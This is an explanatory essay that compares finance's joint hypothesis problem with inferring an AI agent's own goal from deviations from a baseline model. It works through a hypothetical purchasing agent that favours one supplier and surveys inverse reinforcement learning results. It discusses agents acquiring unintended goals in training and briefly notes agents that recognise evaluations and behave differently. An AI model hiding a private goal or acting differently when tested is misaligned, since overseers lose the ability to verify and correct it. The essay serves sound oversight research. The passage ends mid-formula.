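# The joint hypothesis problem in inferring AI agents' own goals from deviations from a baseline

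## The joint hypothesis problem, from stock prices to AI agents

The joint hypothesis problem arises when a claim can be tested only by assuming a second, unproven claim. The name comes from financial economics, where economists cannot test whether a market prices shares correctly without assuming a model of correct prices. If the data contradict the two together, economists cannot tell from that alone which is false. The same problem arises in studying AI agents, which are systems that use AI to carry out tasks with little supervision. An investigator predicts what an agent would do if it only followed its incentives and instructions, sees it do something else, and may conclude that the agent has a goal of its own. That conclusion depends on the prediction being correct.

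### Abnormal returns

The return on a share is what its owner earns over some period, in dividends and price rises, as a percentage of the starting price. Part of any return is ordinary pay for waiting and for bearing risk, so a high return does not by itself show that the price was wrong. Economists look instead at the part that ordinary pay does not cover. MacKinlay (1997), in *Event Studies in Economics and Finance*, gives the standard definition for studies of how an event, such as a merger or an earnings announcement, affects a firm's value. The abnormal return is the actual return minus the normal return, and the normal return is what one would have expected without the event. For share *i* in period *t*:

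AR(i,t) = R(i,t) − E[R(i,t) | X(t)]

R is the actual return, E is the expected value, and X is the information the model of normal returns uses. The actual return comes from the price record, but the normal return has to be computed from a model, and there is more than one to choose from. MacKinlay describes a model that takes the share's own average return as normal and another that relates the share's return to the return of the whole market. The same prices can give different abnormal returns under these two models.

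The best-known pricing model is the capital asset pricing model (CAPM), which William Sharpe and John Lintner developed in the 1960s. Fama and French (2004), in *The Capital Asset Pricing Model*, write it as follows:

E(Rᵢ) = R_f + βᵢ × [E(R_M) − R_f]

R_f is the interest rate on a safe loan, and E(R_M) is the expected return on the market. The difference between them is the market premium, the extra expected return for holding shares. Beta (β) is the covariance of the share's return with the market's return, divided by the variance of the market's return. It is roughly how far the share tends to move when the market moves by one percent.

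Suppose the safe rate is 3%, the market premium 5% and the share's beta 1.2. The model predicts a return of 3 + 1.2 × 5 = 9%. The share earns 12% a year, over a period long enough that luck is an unlikely explanation, so the abnormal return is 3 percentage points.

The market may have priced the share too low, so whoever bought it earned the extra 3 points. Or the price may have been right and the model incomplete, because the share carries a risk that beta does not capture and investors would not hold it without 3 points of extra return. Fama and French's three-factor model, which extends the CAPM, shows how easily the second explanation can account for the 3 points. It adds a term for small firms and a term for firms whose book value (their equity as the accounts record it) is high relative to their market price. For 1927–2003 the average premium on the book-value factor was 5.0% a year.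 If the share in the example has a sensitivity of 0.6 to that factor, none to the size factor and the same beta as before, the predicted return rises by 0.6 × 5 = 3 points, to 12%. The abnormal return is now zero, although only the model has changed.

Gaps of this size occur in real data. Fama and French sorted American shares into ten groups by beta and compared predicted with actual returns for 1928–2003. The CAPM predicted a return of 8.3% a year for the group with the lowest betas, which earned 11.1%, and 16.8% for the group with the highest, which earned 13.7%. Economists broadly agree on figures like these but disagree about what they mean. For example, shares with a high book value relative to price have earned more than the CAPM predicts. Behavioural economists hold that investors overreact to bad news and price struggling firms too low. Fama and French, who call the dispute a "timeworn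 impasse", hold that such firms carry a risk that the CAPM leaves out.

### Why efficiency has no test of its own

The general argument behind that impasse predates the data. Fama (1970), in *Efficient Capital Markets*, defined an efficient market as one in which prices always "fully reflect" available information, and noted that this definition is too general to test. Knowing that a firm's earnings beat expectations, for example, isn't enough to work out how far its price should rise. To predict that, an economist has to specify how prices form, usually by stating what return investors require for a given risk. Even using expected returns adds an assumption to the idea of efficiency, since an average is only one way to summarise what might happen. Fama accepted this as the "unavoidable price" of giving the theory empirical content.

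Two decades later, Fama (1991) put the point more bluntly in a sequel also titled *Efficient Capital Markets*: "market efficiency per se is not testable." When returns look anomalous, Fama wrote, it is ambiguous how to divide the anomaly between an inefficient market and a bad model. Cliff Asness and John Liew, former students of Fama's who became fund managers, likewise note in Institutional Investor's *The Great Divide over Market Efficiency* that the market may be inefficient, the pricing model may be wrong, or both. Based on their own trading, they suspect that the extra return on cheap shares is partly compensation for risk and partly mispricing, in proportions that shift over time.

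Cochrane and Moskowitz, in *Efficient Markets and Empirical Finance*, trace the ambiguity to the pricing formula. In modern asset pricing, an asset's price is a sum over possible future states of the world. Each term multiplies the asset's payoff in that state by the state's probability and by a discount factor, which measures how much investors value money in that state. Efficiency means that the probabilities use all available information, while the pricing model specifies the discount factors. Because the formula always multiplies the two together, a price alone can't separate them. Suppose a contract sells for $30 and pays $100 if a recession comes next year and nothing otherwise. Investors may think a recession is 30% likely and value a dollar in a recession like any other dollar (0.30 × 1.0 × 100 = 30). Or they may think it is 25% likely and value a recession dollar at $1.20, because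 money is scarcer then (0.25 × 1.2 × 100 = 30). Both groups pay $30, but if the available information supports 25%, only the first group is making an error.

A researcher can also assume a pricing model without noticing. In *My Life in Finance*, a memoir on the website of the investment firm Dimensional, Fama recalls that much early work tested efficiency by checking whether a share's past returns predicted its later ones. Researchers took any such correlation as evidence against efficiency. That inference holds only if the return investors require stays constant, or at least does not follow a pattern over time, and Fama thinks both conditions unlikely. This assumption about required returns was a pricing model, but it was so simple that the early researchers did not recognize it as one.

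The problem also affects tests of pricing models, which Fama says people acknowledge less often. Almost every pricing model assumes that markets are efficient, so a test of the model is also a test of efficiency. Someone who trusts the CAPM will read the 3-point gap as a mispriced share, while someone who trusts the market will read it as a defect in the CAPM. The gap alone can't show which of them is right, because each reading depends on what the person assumed beforehand.

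Fama gave "an unequivocal no" to the question of whether the joint hypothesis problem makes work on efficiency or on pricing models uninteresting. The tests had taught economists a great deal about how returns behave, and economists largely agreed on those facts even where they disagreed about efficiency. Even a wrong model helped, because the CAPM's predictions were precise enough for researchers to find that returns on small firms and cheap shares didn't match them. Some tests also depend less on the pricing model than others, especially studies of sudden price movements around a news event.

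### From the market to the agent

An AI model is a program, usually trained on data, that turns inputs into outputs. A language model is one that outputs text. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes AI agents as systems that can act in the world with limited human oversight. An agent's model receives a task and tools, such as a web browser or an order form. It chooses a step, receives the result and chooses the next step, until it determines that the task is complete.

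An agent's behaviour on the job depends partly on its earlier training. A training reward is a number that a rule or a judge assigns to what a model does during training. Reinforcement learning uses these rewards to adjust the model so that highly rewarded behaviour becomes more likely. *AI Agent Systems* (2026), a survey of the field, describes it alongside imitation learning, in which a model learns from demonstrations. An agent brings habits from both to every later task, and the firm that uses it may know little about either kind of training.

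An agent's deployment also influences its behavior, for example through the system prompt, a text that the model reads before anything the user writes and that applies for the whole session. Its author is usually the operator, the person or firm that deploys the agent. The instructions tend to be routine. Lawfare, a publication on law and security, quotes a line from the prompt of Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.5 that directs the model to leave out bullet points and bold type when a person asks for minimal formatting. Lawfare adds that these prompts can change rapidly and that some AI companies do not publish theirs. Observers who cannot see the prompt can misread the model's behavior. For example, one published prompt from Anthropic directs Claude to point people to the company's own documentation when they want fuller advice on how to phrase requests. Someone who saw only the conversations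 might suspect that the model itself favors Anthropic.

To find out whether an agent has aims beyond its job, an investigator starts with a baseline model, which predicts what the agent would do if it responded only to its known incentives and instructions. The residual is the difference between what the agent did and what the baseline model predicted. Finance uses the same word. Fama's Nobel lecture, *Two Pillars of Asset Pricing*, charts the "cumulative average residual" of share returns in the months around a stock split, which is the part of the returns that market movements don't explain.

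The residual interests the investigator because it might come from the agent's own goal, meaning an aim that guides the agent's choices across situations and that the incentives and instructions of its present role do not explain. The agent need not be conscious or have invented the aim, since training can instill one by accident. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which sets out Anthropic's intentions for its models, says that training is far from perfect and that a version of Claude could turn out to have harmful values without anyone intending it.

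The parts correspond as follows.

| In finance | With an AI agent |
|---|---|
| The market | The agent |
| Prices reflect all available information | The agent has no goal of its own |
| Pricing model | Baseline model |
| Actual return | What the agent did |
| Abnormal return, or anomaly | Residual |
| Mispricing | The agent's own goal |
| A risk that the pricing model lacks | An incentive, instruction or custom that the baseline model lacks |

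The last row covers misspecification, which is any error in the baseline model, such as a missing incentive or a false assumption about what the agent believes. A residual caused by such an error, rather than by a goal of the agent's, is called a spurious residual. It corresponds to the 3 points that disappeared once the pricing model included a second kind of risk.

The CAPM follows from explicit assumptions about investors, and decades of data have shown where it fails. A baseline model for an agent is often just one investigator's reading of a scoring rule and a prompt, so it has more room for error. But an investigator can often rerun an agent with one thing changed, which nobody can do with the stock market of 1928. Despite these differences, the logic of the inference is the same in both fields. A joint hypothesis is a claim that can be tested only together with another claim. "This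 agent has no goal of its own" is a joint hypothesis because it yields no prediction about the agent's behaviour without a baseline model.

### The purchasing agent

In a hypothetical example, a company uses an AI agent to buy parts from several suppliers and scores the agent on cost under a written rule. An investigator collects 400 orders that are similar in what the company needed and when. The investigator then writes a simple program that follows only the scoring rule, so it always takes the cheapest offer. The program gives supplier A 80 of the 400 orders (20%), while the agent gave A 140 (35%).

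The program is the baseline model, and the residual is 15 percentage points, or 60 orders. Chance is a poor explanation for a gap this large, because the standard error (the typical sampling error) for a share of 35% in 400 independent orders is about 2.4 points. A's offer was the cheapest on only 80 orders, so on at least 60 of the 140 orders it gave A, the agent passed over a cheaper supplier and accepted a worse score under the written rule. There are four possible explanations for the extra orders.

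- The agent favours A. Something in its training left it with a preference for this supplier, and it would act on that preference under other scoring rules and for other employers too.
- The company's software deducts points when a delivery arrives late, and the written rule does not mention this. A is rarely late. The penalty is an omitted incentive, a reward or penalty that the agent responds to and the baseline leaves out.
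- A once kept the company supplied through a shortage, and the purchasing staff have sent it extra business ever since. No document requires this, but the agent can read years of their orders and messages. Their custom is an informal norm, an unwritten practice that people or agents in an organisation follow and expect of each other.
- A line in the system prompt tells the agent to choose A when the offers are close. This is an operator instruction, a written direction from whoever deploys the agent, and the investigator has not seen it.

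Each of these explanations can account for 140 orders out of 400. If the program included the late-delivery penalty at the right size, its prediction might rise from 20% to 35%, just as adding the second risk factor raised the predicted return from 9% to 12%. The explanations can also combine. If the corrected program gave A 116 orders, or 29%, the penalty would account for 9 of the 15 percentage points and leave 6 to explain. The count of orders contradicts only the combined claim that the agent has no goal of its own and that the program captures everything else it responds to.

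As with stock prices, the inference can also run the other way. Suppose the company has tested the agent in many other settings and found no sign of favourites. Its managers could then treat the 15 points as evidence about the company, and look for a rule or habit that nobody wrote down. They would be holding fixed the claim that the agent has no favourites, just as someone who trusts the market holds its efficiency fixed when interpreting an anomaly. This is no less legitimate than treating the gap as evidence about the agent.

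Also, not every departure from the written rule is misconduct. Askell and colleagues want Claude to heed what they call background desiderata, the implicit standards a good response should meet. Their example is a programmer who would not want the model to switch programming languages but might never think to say so. An agent that picks up the custom about supplier A from the purchasing records may be doing something similar. If the baseline model contains only written rules, such behaviour will always appear as a deviation.

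The company needs to know which explanation is right because they call for different repairs. If the agent itself favours A, the remedy is to retrain, restrict or replace it, and other firms running agents on the same underlying model may have the same problem. If the cause is a hidden penalty, an old custom or a line in the prompt, the company can rewrite the scoring rule, end the custom or delete the line. It may also decide that it likes the result, in which case only the investigator's program needs correcting. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) distinguishes verification, which means checking whether a system meets its specification (the definition of what it should do), from validation, which means checking whether the specification and the finished system meet people's needs. By these definitions, an agent with a private preference for A fails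 verification, while one that faithfully serves a badly designed scoring rule passes verification but fails validation.

The company can make two kinds of mistake. One is false attribution, which means concluding that the agent has its own goal when the baseline was wrong. The company would then retrain or discard a sound agent, and its replacement would still send A 35% of the orders because it would face the same late-delivery penalty. The other is false exoneration, which means blaming the baseline or the circumstances when the agent's own disposition caused the deviation. The company would then rewrite its scoring rule, close the inquiry and give the agent its next job with its preference unchanged.

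## Why a deviation alone cannot reveal a goal

The inference from the purchasing agent's extra orders to a private preference looks like simple elimination. Written out, it runs as follows.

1. An agent that responded only to its known incentives and instructions would give supplier A 20% of the orders.
2. This agent gave A 35%.
3. So this agent responded to something besides its known incentives and instructions.
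4. So it has a goal of its own.

The order record establishes line 2, apart from sampling error. Line 1 is the baseline model, which combines a list of the agent's incentives and instructions with an account of how an agent turns such a list into choices. If that account is wrong, line 3 does not follow. Even if it is right, line 4 does not follow, because the agent may be responding to an incentive missing from the list. An agent's own goal also has to guide its choices across situations, but all 400 orders come from one job.

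An observer can easily be wrong about how an agent turns incentives into choices. Steinhardt and Evans, in a post on the AI Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, list three things an observer can misjudge: the actions open to the agent, the information it has, and its long-term plans. In one of their examples, a person walks to a cafe that has already closed. An observer who assumes that the person knew the opening hours will wrongly conclude that they wanted a walk rather than a drink. An investigator could misjudge the purchasing agent in all three ways. The ordering software might have rejected the cheapest supplier on some days. The agent might have read a notice that a rival was running out of stock. Or A might offer a discount after 150 orders in a year, and the agent might be placing more expensive orders now to earn it.

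### Four parts and one sum

The residual has four possible sources:

residual = effect of the agent's own goal + baseline error + limited competence + chance

Baseline error is the difference between what a competent agent with no goal of its own would do in this job and what the baseline model predicts. Limited competence covers mistakes such as misreading a price list, which can lead the agent to send orders to A even when it is only trying to keep costs down. Chance covers the variation that would appear if the same agent handled another 400 similar orders.

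The investigator observes only the total. Even if competence and chance contribute nothing, the 15 points could be 15 from a goal and none from baseline error, or none and 15, or 6 and 9. They could also be 25 and −10, if the baseline predicts too many orders for A and so hides part of the preference. Likewise, a residual of zero does not rule out a goal, since a goal that adds 10 points and an error of −10 would cancel. Treating the causes as additive is also a simplification. A slight preference for A might change no orders until a late-delivery penalty brings A's offers level with the cheapest, and then the deviation cannot be divided into separate shares for the two causes.

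*The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) describes the same difficulty for failures of any kind. Different faults can produce similar behaviour, so outputs alone cannot show why an agent failed. Looking inside the model may not help either. Researchers can often decode information from a model's internal activity, but this shows only that the information is present, not that the model uses it when it acts.

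A small calculation shows what is missing. Suppose the agent will pay up to $6 more for a part from A than for the same part from a rival. A delivers late 2% of the time and the rival 8%. Let *p* be the cost the agent attaches to a late delivery and *g* the value, in dollars per order, of any preference for A as such. Then:

6 = 0.06 × *p* + *g*

If *p* is $100, the agent has no preference for A. If *p* is $50, the preference is worth $3 an order, and if *p* is zero, it is worth the full $6. This is one equation with two unknowns, so measuring the $6 more precisely does not help. Someone who knew either unknown could work out the other.

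An experimenter who knows an agent's goal can sometimes work out its beliefs from its behaviour. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, a survey for mathematicians, illustrates this with an agent that chooses between two medical treatments and scores points for curing the patient. A hidden condition determines which treatment works. The experimenter varies the probability of that condition and notes where the agent switches treatments. At that point the agent must expect the same benefit from both, which gives an equation for its beliefs about them. Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt proved that, for almost all decision problems of a certain type, an experimenter who repeats this procedure can recover the agent's whole causal model of whatever affects its score. The experimenter has to know the agent's goal, and the agent has to respond almost optimally to every change. Levine adds that recovering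 both the goal and the model from behaviour alone is impossible without further assumptions, because many combinations of the two fit the same behaviour.

This ambiguity matters most when someone wants to predict what the agent will do in a new setting. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) construct a medical AI with two possible internal models, both of which fit all the observed data on two treatments. If patients also take a drug that holds their blood pressure at a fixed level, the models favour different treatments. Behaviour may still rule out some answers, and those that remain compatible with the data are called the identified set.

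### What the deviation is worth as evidence

The deviation is still some evidence about the agent's goal, and an investigator can use Bayes' rule to calculate how much it should change their beliefs. The probabilities below are invented for illustration.

Suppose that before looking at the orders, the investigator thinks there is a 2% chance that the agent has a goal of its own that favours A. If it has such a goal, a residual this large appears in 80% of samples of this size. If it does not, and the baseline is right, a residual this large appears in only 1%. The chance of a goal and such a residual together is 0.02 × 0.80 = 1.6%, and the chance of such a residual without a goal is 0.98 × 0.01 = 0.98%. This one set of orders therefore raises the probability of a goal from 2% to 1.6 / (1.6 + 0.98), or about 62%.

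That calculation assumes the baseline is correct. Suppose instead that there is a 30% chance it is wrong, and that a wrong baseline produces such a residual 40% of the time even when the agent has no goal of its own.

| What is true | Prior probability | Chance of such a residual | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent has its own goal | 2% | 80% | 1.60% |
| No goal, baseline right | 68.6% | 1% | 0.69% |
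| No goal, baseline wrong | 29.4% | 40% | 11.76% |

The products add up to 14.05%, so the probability of a goal given the residual is 1.60 / 14.05, or about 11%. That is more than five times the prior probability, so the residual is evidence of a goal, but it is much stronger evidence that the baseline is wrong. If a goal would produce the residual equally often under a right or a wrong baseline, the probability that the baseline is wrong rises from 30% to about 87%. These orders are therefore more likely to come from a mistake in the program than from a goal.

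It is natural to respond by collecting more orders. More data of the same kind does remove some of the uncertainty. In a large enough sample a real preference for A would always show, so the 80% rises towards 100%, and chance would never produce a gap of 15 points, so the 1% falls towards zero. The 40% does not move. It stands for the share of possible baseline errors that would push the prediction off by this much in this direction. If the program leaves out a late-delivery penalty, it leaves it out on every order, and the ten-thousandth order shows the same gap as the first. With unlimited data the probability of a goal is:

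0.02 / (0.02 + 0.98 × 0.30 × 0.40) = 0.02 / 0.1376 ≈ 14.5%

That is the ceiling. All the further observation in the world takes the investigator from about 11% to about 14.5%.

An investigator can exceed the ceiling by mistakenly treating repeated residuals as independent evidence. Suppose the agent's next nine batches of orders all show the same residual as the first. If the investigator raises both likelihoods to the tenth power, 80% under the goal and 40% under the wrong baseline, the probability of a goal comes out at almost 99%. But the batches share one baseline, so if it is wrong for one batch, it is wrong for all ten.

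Steinhardt and Evans ran a simulation in which this kind of false confidence builds up. Alice has nine days to finish a tedious task and leaves it until the last possible day. One program inferred how much she cared about the task by assuming she was rational apart from random noise. After six days of waiting, it was very confident that she did not care. A second program, given the same observations, allowed for the possibility that Alice procrastinates, and it never became confident that she did not care. When Alice finally did the work, the first program's estimate went back to about where it had started, because its model could fit the whole sequence only by assuming heavy noise.

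Reducing the doubt about the baseline raises the highest probability of a goal that the data can support. With the other numbers unchanged, the investigator would need to cut the chance of a wrong baseline from 30% to about 5% before unlimited data could bring the probability of a goal to one half. For that probability to reach 90%, the chance of a wrong baseline would have to be below 0.6%. Checking the company's scoring software may therefore help more than collecting another year of orders.

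### Inferring a reward from behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a family of methods that use an agent's behaviour to infer the reward it is pursuing. The researcher looks for a reward function (a rule that scores actions and their results) that would explain what the agent does.

To infer a reward function from behaviour, the researcher needs a behavioural model, which describes how an agent with a given reward function would act. The purchasing investigator's baseline is a behavioural model ("take the option that scores best") applied to one reward function, the written scoring rule. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) separates two difficulties. The first is that several reward functions may produce the same behaviour, so the answer is ambiguous even when the behavioural model is right. The second is that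 the behavioural model may be wrong. Skalse and Abate wrote with human subjects in mind and expect no model of human behaviour to be entirely free of error, except perhaps in very narrow domains.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, studied an observer who knows neither the agent's reward nor how the agent acts on it. They divide the agent into a reward function *R* and a planner *p*, which turns a reward function into a policy, a complete rule for what to do in every situation. The observer knows only the policy π, where *p*(*R*) = π. Their first theorem is that for any policy and any reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that policy. The proof is to choose the planner that produces π whatever reward function it receives. More observation cannot help, because they assume the observer already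 knows the entire policy.

Armstrong and Mindermann show that this result holds even when the observer prefers simpler hypotheses, although many results of this kind do not. They measure the complexity of a planner and reward function pair by the length of the shortest program that outputs a description of both. For any policy, they then construct three such pairs that fit it.

- The planner ignores the reward and always produces π, and the reward is zero everywhere.
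- The planner takes the action with the highest immediate reward, and the reward is 1 for doing what π does and 0 for anything else.
- The planner takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, and the reward is −1 for doing what π does and 0 for anything else.

For the purchasing agent, the first pair describes a buyer with no aims, the second a buyer whose aim is to place exactly the orders it placed, and the third a buyer that wants to avoid exactly those orders and fails every time. All three are absurd, but they are about as simple as any explanation can be. Applying the planner to the reward in any pair that fits the behaviour, including the true pair, produces π, so no such pair can be much simpler than π. Each absurd pair is π with a few lines of code added. Similarly, if we reverse the reward in the true pair and also reverse the planner, so that it pursues the opposite of whatever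 reward it receives, the behaviour is unchanged and the description is only slightly longer. We therefore cannot use simplicity to distinguish an agent that prefers A from one that prefers to avoid A but always defeats itself.

Two parts of the argument are weaker than the rest. First, a program's length depends on the programming language, and someone could design a language in which the true pair has the shortest description. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore limit their claim to languages that can express a few basic operations briefly. Second, they argue but do not prove that the true pair is more complex than the absurd ones. Their evidence is the amount of detail in human biases, which may not apply to an AI agent whose competence a laboratory can measure.

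They conclude that an observer needs what they call normative assumptions about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. People routinely make such assumptions about each other, and often agree on them. An investigator who reasons that the agent is a competent buyer, and so must have wanted to use A, is also making one.

Results about IRL also tend to assume that the agent behaves the same whether or not anyone is collecting data. According to *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026), an agent that can recognise an evaluation breaks this assumption, so a finite number of tests may not identify its objective even where classical IRL would succeed.

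### How small errors become large ones

Armstrong and Mindermann's observer knows nothing about the planner. An investigator usually knows something, so it matters whether a nearly correct behavioural model gives a nearly correct answer. Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out which errors the standard models tolerate, given unlimited data. A model that assumes the agent always acts optimally tolerates none. The Boltzmann rationality model, which tolerates more, assumes the agent chooses better actions more often but sometimes chooses worse ones. A researcher who uses it can misjudge how noisy the agent is and still recover a reward function with the right optimal behaviour, provided the real agent tries every action sometimes and the best ones most often.

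A mistake about the discount factor or the transition function is not harmless under any of the standard models. The discount factor is the number by which the agent multiplies a reward for each step of delay, and the transition function gives the probability of each result of each action.

Their sequel, *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024), defines a distance between reward functions that runs from 0, when they rank all policies the same way, to 1, when they rank them in opposite ways. Most pairs of reward functions are about 0.5 apart, which means they are almost unrelated. The paper proves that if the assumed discount factor or transition function is even slightly wrong, IRL cannot guarantee that the reward function it infers is less than 0.5 from the true one.

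A numerical version of their example shows how this happens. An agent can go straight to the finish for a reward of 1 or take a two-step detour for no reward, so it goes straight. The researcher assumes a discount factor of 0.90 and considers a different reward function, which gives 900 for the first step of the detour and −1,000 for the second. With that discount factor the detour is worth 900 − 0.90 × 1,000 = 0, so this reward function also predicts that the agent goes straight, and the researcher cannot rule it out. But if the agent's real discount factor is 0.89, the detour would be worth 900 − 0.89 × 1,000 = 10, and an agent with this reward function would take it. An error of 0.01 may therefore lead the researcher to settle on a reward function that favors the detour, when the agent wants to go straight. A smaller error would have the same effect if the rewards and penalties were larger.

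The theorem applies to environments with a finite number of states and actions, in which actions affect what happens next. It also assumes a behavioural model that ignores any reshuffling of rewards over time that leaves the ranking of policies unchanged, as all the standard models do. It is a worst-case result, which shows that the inference goes badly wrong for some reward function, though it may go well for most. Few people would seriously propose a reward with two huge payments that happen to cancel, like the 900 and the 1,000. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that a narrower set of candidate rewards might exclude such cases, but the researcher would then have to be sure that the true reward was still in the set.

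For the purchasing agent, getting the transition function wrong would mean misjudging what the agent expects to happen when it places an order, such as how often each supplier delivers late. Getting the discount factor wrong would mean misjudging how much the agent values next year's savings. The scoring rule need not record either.

### When a better model gives a better answer

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, reach a more hopeful conclusion despite a negative result. They prove that when actions vary continuously, there is always a possible person whose behaviour the researcher's model predicts almost exactly but whose reward the researcher will still get badly wrong. However, to construct this person they had to change the behaviour at exactly the actions that appear in the data, and they think real people are unlikely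 to differ from a model in this way.

Their main theorem gives a guarantee. Let θ* be the numbers that describe the true reward and θ̃ the researcher's estimate. Then:

average of ‖θ̃ − θ*‖² ≤ (2 / *c*) × *D*

*D* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. Here it compares what the person does with what the model predicts, averaged over the situations the person reaches. Halving the error in the model also halves the upper limit on the error in the reward, but a better model is not guaranteed to give a better estimate of the reward.

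The theorem rests on two assumptions. First, exactly one reward function fits the data best when the researcher uses the correct behavioural model. Second, the logarithm of each action's probability, plotted against the reward parameters, curves downwards everywhere by at least *c*. Roughly, this means that if raising a reward makes an action less likely, raising it further will not make the action more likely again. If someone already prefers chocolate to vanilla, making chocolate more rewarding will not make them more likely to choose vanilla. Hong and colleagues think many natural biases satisfy this condition, but they give a simple navigation problem that violates it.

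Their experiments fit the theorem. They simulated agents with false beliefs or too little patience in small grid worlds and in Lunar Lander, a game in which the player lands a spacecraft. Small errors in the model led to small errors in the inferred reward. They then trained a program to imitate ten people playing Lunar Lander, who tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. As the researchers' model moved from near-perfect play towards the way these people played, the inferred reward became steadily more accurate. An earlier paper, *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021), supports the same advice. In its experiments, irrational behaviour sometimes made a reward easier to infer, but assuming the wrong kind of rationality harmed the inference far more than the irrationality did.

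Skalse and Abate object to both assumptions, since in most real problems several reward functions fit equally well and nobody has shown that the curvature condition usually holds. They also object to measuring error by the distance between parameters, because two reward functions can be very close by that measure and still rank all policies in opposite orders. A tiny reward and a tiny penalty for the same act are one example.

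The two groups' theorems are compatible because they start from different assumptions. Hong and colleagues assume that the data would single out one reward if the behavioural model were right, and they explicitly set aside the problem of ambiguity. Skalse and Abate allow almost any reward function and examine what could go wrong. An investigator with a short list of possible goals, such as a fixed dollar bonus for one supplier or another, may be close to meeting Hong and colleagues' assumption, and then each correction to the baseline is worth making. But the list has to include the agent's actual goal. If the agent is responding to a late-delivery penalty and the list contains only preferences for particular suppliers, the best-fitting entry may still be "favours A". Hong and colleagues warn that someone who relies on their guarantee where its conditions fail could make a catastrophically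 bad inference without knowing it.

### Whether the argument proves too much

This problem resembles the Duhem–Quine thesis in the philosophy of science. The physicist Pierre Duhem argued in 1906 that an experiment never tests one hypothesis alone, because every prediction also depends on assumptions about the instruments and the surroundings. The philosopher W. V. O. Quine extended the point to all knowledge in 1951. If the thesis applies to all knowledge, it seems to give no special reason to doubt conclusions about AI agents. If it did defeat those conclusions, it would also defeat every other scientific result.

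Two cases from astronomy illustrate the thesis. In the early nineteenth century, Uranus strayed from the path that Newton's theory predicted. Astronomers kept the theory and assumed their list of planets was incomplete. Urbain Le Verrier calculated where an unknown planet would have to be, and in 1846 observers in Berlin found Neptune close to that position. Mercury's orbit also deviated from the prediction, and Le Verrier again proposed an unseen planet, which he called Vulcan. Nobody ever found it, and in 1915 Albert Einstein explained the deviation with a new theory of gravity. In both cases, the gap between the observed and calculated orbits did not show whether the theory or the list of planets was wrong.

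The best reply to the objection is that the thesis applies everywhere, but how much it weakens a conclusion depends on how doubtful the other assumptions are. In the calculation above, a 30% doubt about the baseline cut the probability of a goal from 62% to 11%. A 1% doubt would have cut it only to 54%. Astronomers have little doubt about a telescope's optics because they have spent centuries testing telescopes on stars whose positions they already know. An investigator who wrote a baseline last week, from a scoring rule and whatever prompts were available, has no such record to rely on. The argument therefore counts against conclusions that rest on an untested baseline, not against conclusions in general.

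Every test for a goal relies on some assumption, so it would be unreasonable to demand proof without any. Investigators can still test where competing explanations predict different things. When Uranus strayed from its predicted orbit, astronomers considered whether an unseen planet was pulling on it or Newton's law of gravity was wrong. They settled the question by pointing a telescope at the place where the unseen planet was predicted to be.

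### Whether the simplest explanation should win

Another objection is that, even if several explanations fit, the investigator should choose the simplest. On this view, "The agent favours A" is a short explanation, while the alternatives assume unwritten penalties, past shortages or hidden lines in a prompt. If investigators can always invent another alternative, they will never be able to conclude that an agent has a goal.

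Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem is a partial answer, since simplicity alone does not exclude even the buyer that always defeats itself. But one could fairly reply that no investigator takes that buyer seriously. The sensible assumption that the agent is reasonably good at getting what it wants rules out the absurd pairs, and investigators can then use simplicity to choose among the remaining explanations.

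The remaining explanations, however, are about equally simple. A programmer could make the investigator's program favour A by adding a dollar bonus for each order that goes to A, or make it respond to late deliveries by adding a dollar charge for expected lateness. Either change adds a single term with one number to fit, and either could bring the prediction to 35%. "The agent favours A" sounds shorter only because it leaves out how strongly the agent favours A, on which orders, and how it came to do so.

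A simple but wrong explanation can also predict actions more accurately than a nearly correct one. Steinhardt and Evans imagine someone who does a boring task for 99 days to achieve something important on day 100. The theory that this person enjoys boring tasks predicts 99 of the 100 days correctly. The true theory, that the person is working towards the goal, could predict all 100, but a small mistake about the details of the plan would bring its accuracy below 99%. A method that selects theories for fit and simplicity would then choose the wrong motive.

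The simpler cause is not always the more common one. Companies often penalise late deliveries, while it would be unusual for an agent to develop a lasting attachment to one supplier in training. This background knowledge belongs in the prior probabilities, where other people can see and dispute it. The priors used above are 2% for the goal and 30% for the faulty baseline. An investigator who thinks these figures make the goal too improbable can change them, but should have a reason other than that the goal takes fewer words to describe.

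Simplicity becomes more useful once the explanations predict different things. A bonus for choosing A and a penalty for lateness lead to the same orders as long as A is the punctual supplier. If A became as unreliable as its rivals, an agent that favours A would keep paying extra, while an agent that avoids delays would stop. If the 400 orders include no such case, the investigator has to create one, for example by running the agent again on the same offers with A's delivery record changed.

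## Omitted incentives, real and imagined

A baseline that leaves out an incentive produces what statisticians call omitted-variable bias. This bias arises when a study ignores a factor that affects the outcome and also differs between the cases being compared. The study then credits the factor's effect to something else. If coffee drinkers smoke more than other people, a study of coffee and health that ignores smoking will blame coffee for some of the harm that cigarettes do. For a missing incentive, the formula is:

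bias = effect of the missing incentive × its association with the situations compared

If either term is zero, there is no bias, so a penalty can't distort the result if the agent ignores it or if it affects both sides of a comparison equally.

### The late-delivery penalty, worked through

Suppose the software deducts points for late delivery only on urgent orders, and the company's stock records show that half of the purchasing agent's 400 orders were urgent. Supplier A is rarely late, so the penalty makes A the best choice for 45% of the urgent orders. For the other 200 orders, A is the best choice only when it is cheapest, which is 20% of the time. The corrected baseline therefore gives A 90 urgent orders and 40 others, for a total of 130, or 32.5% of all orders, compared with 20% under the original baseline.

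The same result follows from the formula. Let *y* be the percentage chance that an order goes to A. Let *x* be 1 if the agent makes the choice and 0 if the investigator's program does, and let *z* be 1 if the late-delivery penalty enters into the choice and 0 if it does not. Then:

*y* = 20 + *b* × *x* + *c* × *z*

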